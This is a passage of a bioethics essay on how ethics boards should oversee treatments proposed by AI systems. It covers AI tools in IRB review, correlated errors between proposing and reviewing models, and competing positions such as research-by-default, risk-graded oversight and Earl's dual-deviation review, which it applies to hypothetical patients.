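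Staff also have to act on the first warning. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, a volunteer taking repeated doses of an experimental drug fell ill and went to the hospital one evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five people in his group another dose. The first volunteer died a week later, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms. A written rule to pause all dosing after any unexplained hospital admission could have protected the others from that last dose.

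Starting small is harder when a treatment cannot be undone. A patient can stop taking adalimumab, but a surgeon cannot easily reverse a new operation, and a gene edit is meant to be permanent. For those treatments, a board should want more evidence before the first patient is treated.

### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

IRBs have begun to use AI themselves, partly because many are short of staff. The bioethics researcher Joel Seah, quoted in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, says some US offices have only one person. He and his colleagues propose language models built for ethics review, which could flag missing information. In June 2025, the IRB at App State, a university in North Carolina, launched a tool that checks draft applications for inconsistencies and unclear writing. More than 80% of the applications the board receives each year need some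 editing.

Published tests are still limited. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* describes a pilot with Japanese research documents, in which GPT-4o with customized prompts gave more accurate and consistent answers than GPT-4. But the researchers had no agreed set of correct answers to check the output against, and only one person evaluated it. Both models are now well out of date. The pilot suggests that AI can help with paperwork, but provides no evidence that it can spot a dangerous treatment.

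In *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025), supporters of using AI in ethics review told *Science* that it could find errors and omissions, leaving people more time for difficult ethical questions. Critics worried that reviewers would rely on it too much. TechInHSR's *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* reports that European guidance advises against substantial use of generative AI to evaluate research proposals, because the systems make mistakes and uploading unpublished work could expose it.

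An AI check may be less reliable when the same model proposed the treatment. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives investigators prompts for using Claude to write recruitment materials and to check the whole submission before the IRB sees it. This is a sensible way to catch missing forms. But if Claude had also suggested the treatment, it might miss its own mistake, and an IRB that used a similar model could miss it too.

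Suppose AI-proposed treatments contain ten serious errors. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss two. A reviewer who shares the proposer's blind spots and catches only 30% would miss seven, yet the board might feel safer because the proposal had passed an extra check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge on material that included health conversations. According to its subtitle, the newer kind was cheaper and faster but "wrong in the same places".

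Using another company's model to check a proposal may help a little, but a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test, helps more. GAO suggested mock protocols as one way to find out how well IRBs protect people. A hospital could plant known errors in such protocols, such as a tenfold overdose or a citation to a paper that found the opposite, and record which ones its AI tool and its human reviewers each miss. The hospital could then use the tool to check for the errors it reliably catches and assign the rest to people.

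## Should AI-proposed treatments count as research by default?

An IRB can check a proposal's claims and insist on a cautious first dose only if someone sends it the proposal. In the United States, nobody has to submit an off-label prescription or a new operation that uses ordinary instruments. One remedy would be to treat every unprecedented AI proposal as research. The alternatives are to judge the treatment without regard to its source, to match oversight to the risk, or to leave the choice to the patient and the doctor.

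Two hypothetical cases show how these positions differ. A woman has a few weeks to live and has run out of standard treatments. An AI system suggests an approved drug that is cheap and has mild side effects, though nobody has taken it for her disease. A man has migraines that his tablets control fairly well. The system suggests an irreversible operation to cut a nerve that no surgeon has cut for this purpose.

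Few authors seem to have written about AI-generated treatment proposals. Recent work mostly deals with AI as a tool in the clinic. For example, Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that in trials of autonomous systems, investigators should evaluate the complete care pathway, including follow-up, as well as the model's accuracy. That principle is useful for something like Utah's prescribing pilots, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor who tries an AI system's idea is doing research.

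### Treat every unprecedented proposal as research

The argument for research by default has three premises and a conclusion:

- Nobody has verified that the treatment helps people with this disease, so its expected benefit is a guess.
- An AI system can give the same advice to many doctors, so one mistake can harm many patients before anyone notices.
- Research rules already provide independent review beforehand and planned collection of results.
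- Doctors should therefore use these treatments under research rules unless they have a good reason not to.

Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Advances in Healthcare and Medical Deontology*, come closest to saying that AI-proposed treatments should count as research by default. Writing about a revision of the Italian code of medical ethics, they argue that doctors should view any intervention involving AI tools as potentially experimental. Their two main reasons are that doctors often can't see how the system reached its answer and that each patient's body may respond in ways no model fully predicts.

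If unpredictable responses in patients' bodies made a treatment research, many drugs that doctors choose without AI would count as research too. The proposal is also very broad, because it covers software that only estimates a patient's risk. And Tambone and colleagues compare the uncertainty to that of an off-label prescription, which needs no ethics review in the United States. Their demands about consent are easier to accept. They want doctors to explain in plain language what the algorithm contributed and how it might be biased, and to let patients withdraw consent at any time.

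The physicians Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu make a stricter argument: they would confine nearly all untested treatments to research, whether or not AI proposed them. They estimate that about 35% of standard medical practices would prove useless or harmful if properly tested, and they expect new ones to do no better. The bioethicist Jake Earl disputes this inference in *Innovative Practice, Clinical Research, and the Ethical Advancement of Medicine* (2019). He argues that the share of failures matters less than how much good or harm each treatment does. For example, a useless HIV test does far more damage than a useless baldness remedy.

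For the dying woman, the main problem with research by default is delay. If half of the patients like her die within 30 days, a four-day review would come too late for about 9% of them, and a 30-day review for half. The rule would also treat her differently from a patient whose doctor had thought of the same drug. That gives doctors a reason to keep quiet about the AI system's part in the idea, and a safety rule should not encourage that.

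The rule's scope would also be hard to define. In *Knowing One's Way Around*, an editorial on Earl's article, Agich considers it infeasible to send all innovation to IRBs because doctors constantly adapt treatments. Even giving a proven drug to someone who would not have qualified for its trials is a kind of innovation. A rule for AI proposals alone would cover less, but someone would still have to decide whether a chatbot's passing suggestion counted as a proposal.

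Supporters can answer the complaint about delay with an exemption, as Prasad and Cifu do for patients whose condition is exceedingly rare or dire. One IRB member can also review an urgent case quickly. But review is only part of what makes research valuable. If a hospital labels one woman's treatment "research" and nobody combines her result with others, she goes through the paperwork of a study without other patients learning anything from it.

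A formal trial can also come too early. The arterial switch, an operation for babies whose two main heart arteries are transposed, gave worse results than the alternatives for decades before surgeons improved it enough to make it the best treatment. Earl argues that an early trial could have ended its development. That concern is fair, but many early patients had an operation that was worse than the alternatives, and they had an especially strong claim to be told that it was unproven.

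### Judge the treatment and ignore its source

A pill has the same effect whoever suggested it, so if reviewers can examine the evidence for it directly, two patients who take it on the same evidence should get the same protection. US drug rules already work this way, as does the advice of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists quoted in Bernstein's *"Innovative Treatment" vs Research*. The college wants doctors to move an innovation into formal research if it departs significantly from standard practice, if its risks are unknown or potentially significant, or if they want to produce generalizable knowledge. A first-ever operation meets at least two of those conditions whether a surgeon or a computer proposed it.

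Evidence about a new treatment is usually limited, and the source of the proposal is part of that evidence. Suppose that 20% of a specialist's ideas for new drug uses work, compared with 7% of a computer's. Each suggests a drug, and both drugs pass a laboratory test that 80% of effective treatments and 10% of ineffective ones pass. The specialist's drug then has a 67% chance of working, and the computer's has a 38% chance. A reviewer who ignored the source would judge the two drugs equally likely to work.

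Reviewers can include a proposal's source in their estimate, so this doesn't require a separate legal category for AI. The source also matters less as other evidence accumulates. If both drugs passed a second, independent test of the same quality, their chances would be 94% and 83%. If an AI system's record became better than the specialist's, the same reasoning would favor the AI system.

But reviewers can also learn from a treatment's source how many other patients may receive the same suggestion, which they can't learn from a laboratory test. So even someone who wants to judge only the treatment has a good reason to ask where it came from.

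### Grade oversight by risk

According to the third position, the line between research and practice is a poor guide to danger. A low-risk study of computer reminders may need an ethics board's approval, while the man's nerve operation does not. If oversight is meant to protect people, it should depend on how much they could be harmed and how uncertain the danger is.

Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and four colleagues made the best-known case for this in two companion articles in 2013. The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013) calls one of the six, Tom Beauchamp, a chief architect of the Belmont Report. The group accepted that the distinction between research and practice had once been useful but argued that modern medicine had blurred it. Hospitals now collect data systematically as part of ordinary care, so systematic data collection no longer distinguishes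 research from care. Nearly all children with cancer receive treatment under research protocols, and doctors regard joining a trial as standard care.

The group also questioned whether research is more dangerous than ordinary care. Reviews had found that patients in trials did no worse than patients outside them. In ordinary care, a surgeon may perform an operation they rarely do, with no independent review. The group concluded that the current system overprotects people in harmless studies and underprotects patients who receive unproven treatments.

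*An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) proposes, as an alternative, seven obligations for a system that produces knowledge as a normal part of giving care. Four are fairly familiar: respect patients, respect clinicians' judgment, provide each patient with the best care and avoid burdens such as loss of privacy. The other three are to reduce unjust inequalities, to learn continuously from care and, for patients, to contribute to that learning.

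Patients would therefore have a duty to let a hospital add their anonymized records to a study or put their results in a registry, provided the data were secure. They would not be obliged to join a randomized trial of an untested device, which would still require their express consent. If 40 doctors each tried the same AI-suggested drug, all 40 would have to share their results. The framework's table of who bears each obligation includes researchers, clinicians, administrators, payers and purchasers, but not software developers. An updated version would need to add developers, since the AI's developer may be the only one who knows about all 40 patients.

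Critics worry about what research subjects would lose if the distinction between research and care were abandoned. *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships* (2013) argues that the distinction matters for the relationship between doctor and patient, and that hospitals can learn from care without giving it up. A patient normally assumes that her doctor's advice is meant for her good. People in trials often make the same assumption wrongly, a mistake ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. If nobody tells patients when they have moved from care into research, more of them will probably make this mistake.

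A graded system could meet this concern by keeping today's protections for trials and adding new ones for risky care. But Faden and colleagues left for later work the decision about which activities need prior review and which need express consent. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether research subjects would have less protection than they do now.

*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) offers a more detailed scheme, though it grades AI tools and not the treatments they propose. It sorts tools into standard, innovative and experimental use, and requires a research ethics committee's approval for innovative and experimental use. It judges tools by the risk from their outputs and doesn't require them to be explainable, since doctors prescribe drugs such as paracetamol without fully understanding how they work.

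Allen and colleagues' method for calculating risk would need a correction before anyone applied it to untested treatments. They multiply a harm's probability by its severity and by the uncertainty of the estimates, defined as one divided by the level of confidence. A poorly understood harm therefore counts for more, which is sensibly cautious. But they do the same for benefits, which wrongly makes a drug's benefits look larger when less is known about it. Read literally, the method would give a score of 0.5 (0.1 × 5) to a drug with a 10% chance of saving a patient if reviewers had only 20% confidence in that estimate. A proven drug with a 40% chance would score 0.4.

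Any grading scheme also requires someone to estimate the risk of a treatment that nobody has tried. A safer default would be to give the highest grade to any treatment whose effects are both unknown and irreversible, and to lower the grade as results come in.

### Earl's dual-deviation review

Earl's own proposal keeps the distinction between research and practice but requires doctors to explain why they are using an innovative treatment as practice rather than studying it as research. He calls it dual-deviation review because an innovative treatment departs from two standards. The first is the care that a fair-minded group of experts would recommend if they had time to weigh all the evidence. The second is what Earl calls the research standard, a doctor's professional duty to help improve medicine through research and other learning. Existing hospital policies usually require doctors to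 justify only the first departure.

The review works like this:

1. A doctor plans a treatment that departs from the experts' standard in order to improve a patient's health. If experts would recommend only supportive care, any attempt to treat the disease counts.
2. Expert colleagues, hospital officials or both review the plan before treatment. They ask why the usual care is inadequate and why the doctor isn't offering the new treatment in a study.
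3. The reviewers can look again after a few patients, when early results may show whether a trial is feasible.
4. If the doctor's reasons are weak, the hospital or professional society withholds its support and protection. A doctor who skips the review may face penalties.

Earl lists eight reasons that could justify keeping a treatment outside research. For example, the disease may be too rare to study, the technique may still be changing, or the patient may be ineligible for an existing trial. A lack of money or collaborators can also count. He prefers relying on such reasons to setting a fixed limit on the number of patients, because some treatments take longer to develop than others and a limit could deny a suitable patient her best option.

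The vitamin C case that opens Earl's article shows why the second look matters. In January 2016, Paul Marik, a doctor in Virginia, gave vitamin C, a steroid and thiamine to a 53-year-old woman who was dying of sepsis, and she recovered. After two more successes, his hospital adopted the combination as standard care. A study by Marik's team reported that the death rate from severe sepsis there fell from 40.4% to 8.5%, but the study compared patients treated in different months and did not randomize them.

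Later trials did not confirm that result. In LOVIT, a 2022 trial of vitamin C alone, 44.5% of patients on the vitamin died or still needed organ support after 28 days, compared with 38.5% on placebo. A reviewer could reasonably have approved treating Marik's first patient, since she was dying and the ingredients were familiar. After the third patient, though, a reviewer would have had a strong case for a trial. Sepsis is common, so there were enough patients for one.

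Earl's list of acceptable reasons is broad enough that AI proposals would often qualify. Companies rarely sponsor trials of old drugs, so many doctors could truthfully cite a lack of money. If 40 hospitals each had one patient with an unusual disease, reviewers at each hospital could also conclude that a trial was impossible, even though the hospitals together had enough patients for one. For AI proposals, reviewers should therefore ask the developer how many other doctors have received the same suggestion.

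Earl concedes that exceptions could let a harmful treatment spread, but argues that no one knows how that danger compares with the danger of testing too early. He also wants hospitals to share outcomes, which he thinks would help but could not replace a trial. A similar approach may be developing for products made for one patient. According to *From roadmap to a sustainable end-to-end individualized therapy pathway*, opinion is moving toward treating those based on established platforms as innovative practice with some required data collection. There are no agreed international rules for overseeing such innovative practice.

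### Leave it to the patient and the doctor

A competent adult may accept risks to her own body. The dying woman has more at stake than anyone on a committee. If the committee cannot predict what the drug will do either, its case for overruling her is weak. Right-to-try advocates use this kind of argument for patients who have exhausted approved treatments. Earl accepts much of it. He thinks interfering with an informed choice needs a good justification, and that treating one patient adds little to the risk that a bad idea will spread.

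However, the information a patient needs to make an informed choice about an AI-proposed treatment is hard to get. She may mistake a computer's score for her chance of recovery, and her doctor may be unable to correct her. Clinics can also profit from her hope, and Agich blames profit for helping to spread unproven stem cell treatments for orthopedic conditions. Other patients lose too, because a private arrangement between one doctor and one patient leaves no record for anyone else to learn from.

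Defenders of the right to choose can reply that patients choose heart surgery every day without being able to evaluate the studies behind it. Patients need an honest adviser, and an independent adviser can inform their choice without being able to veto it. Doctors could also report outcomes with little burden on the patient. Defenders can accept both independent advice and outcome reporting as conditions.

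Dropping independent review altogether is harder to defend. Agich reports Chapman and colleagues' point that the FDA's expanded access meets Earl's standard, while right to try does not because it involves no third-party review of the treatment. Since the FDA already allows nearly every single-patient request, patients gain little freedom by avoiding its review, and they lose the chance that a reviewer will notice an unsafe dose.

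### The two patients

| Position | Approved drug for the dying woman | Nerve operation for the stable man |
|---|---|---|
| Research by default | Allowed after a quick review or under an exemption | Allowed only in a study that an IRB has approved |
| Judge only the treatment | Allowed as ordinary off-label care | Formal research, because the operation is new and its risks are unknown |
| Grade by risk | Allowed with light review and a report of the outcome | Strictest review |
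| Dual-deviation review | Allowed, since she may die before a study could start | Surgeon must justify operating at all, and doing so outside a study |
| Patient and doctor decide | Allowed | Allowed if the man gives informed consent |

The woman can get her drug under every position, although under research by default she can get it only if the review is fast. Under all but the last position, someone independent would have to examine the man's operation first. The last position is weaker for him than for her, because right-to-try arguments rely heavily on patients having no time and little to lose. She could lose her only chance during a six-month review. He would spend six more months on tablets that work fairly well, while a bad operation could disable him for life.

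Current US law is closest to the most permissive row, because neither treatment needs outside approval. That result fits every position reasonably well in the woman's case, but conflicts with all but one in the man's.

The positions differ more on cases in between. Suppose an AI system suggests a familiar drug to 1,000 people with a stable heart condition. Each prescription looks like a minor off-label decision, as prescriptions for heart rhythm drugs did before CAST. If this drug were as harmful as those were, it would cause about 48 extra deaths within ten months. Research by default and a learning health care system would both require someone to count the deaths, but reviewing each prescription separately or leaving it to the patient and doctor would not.
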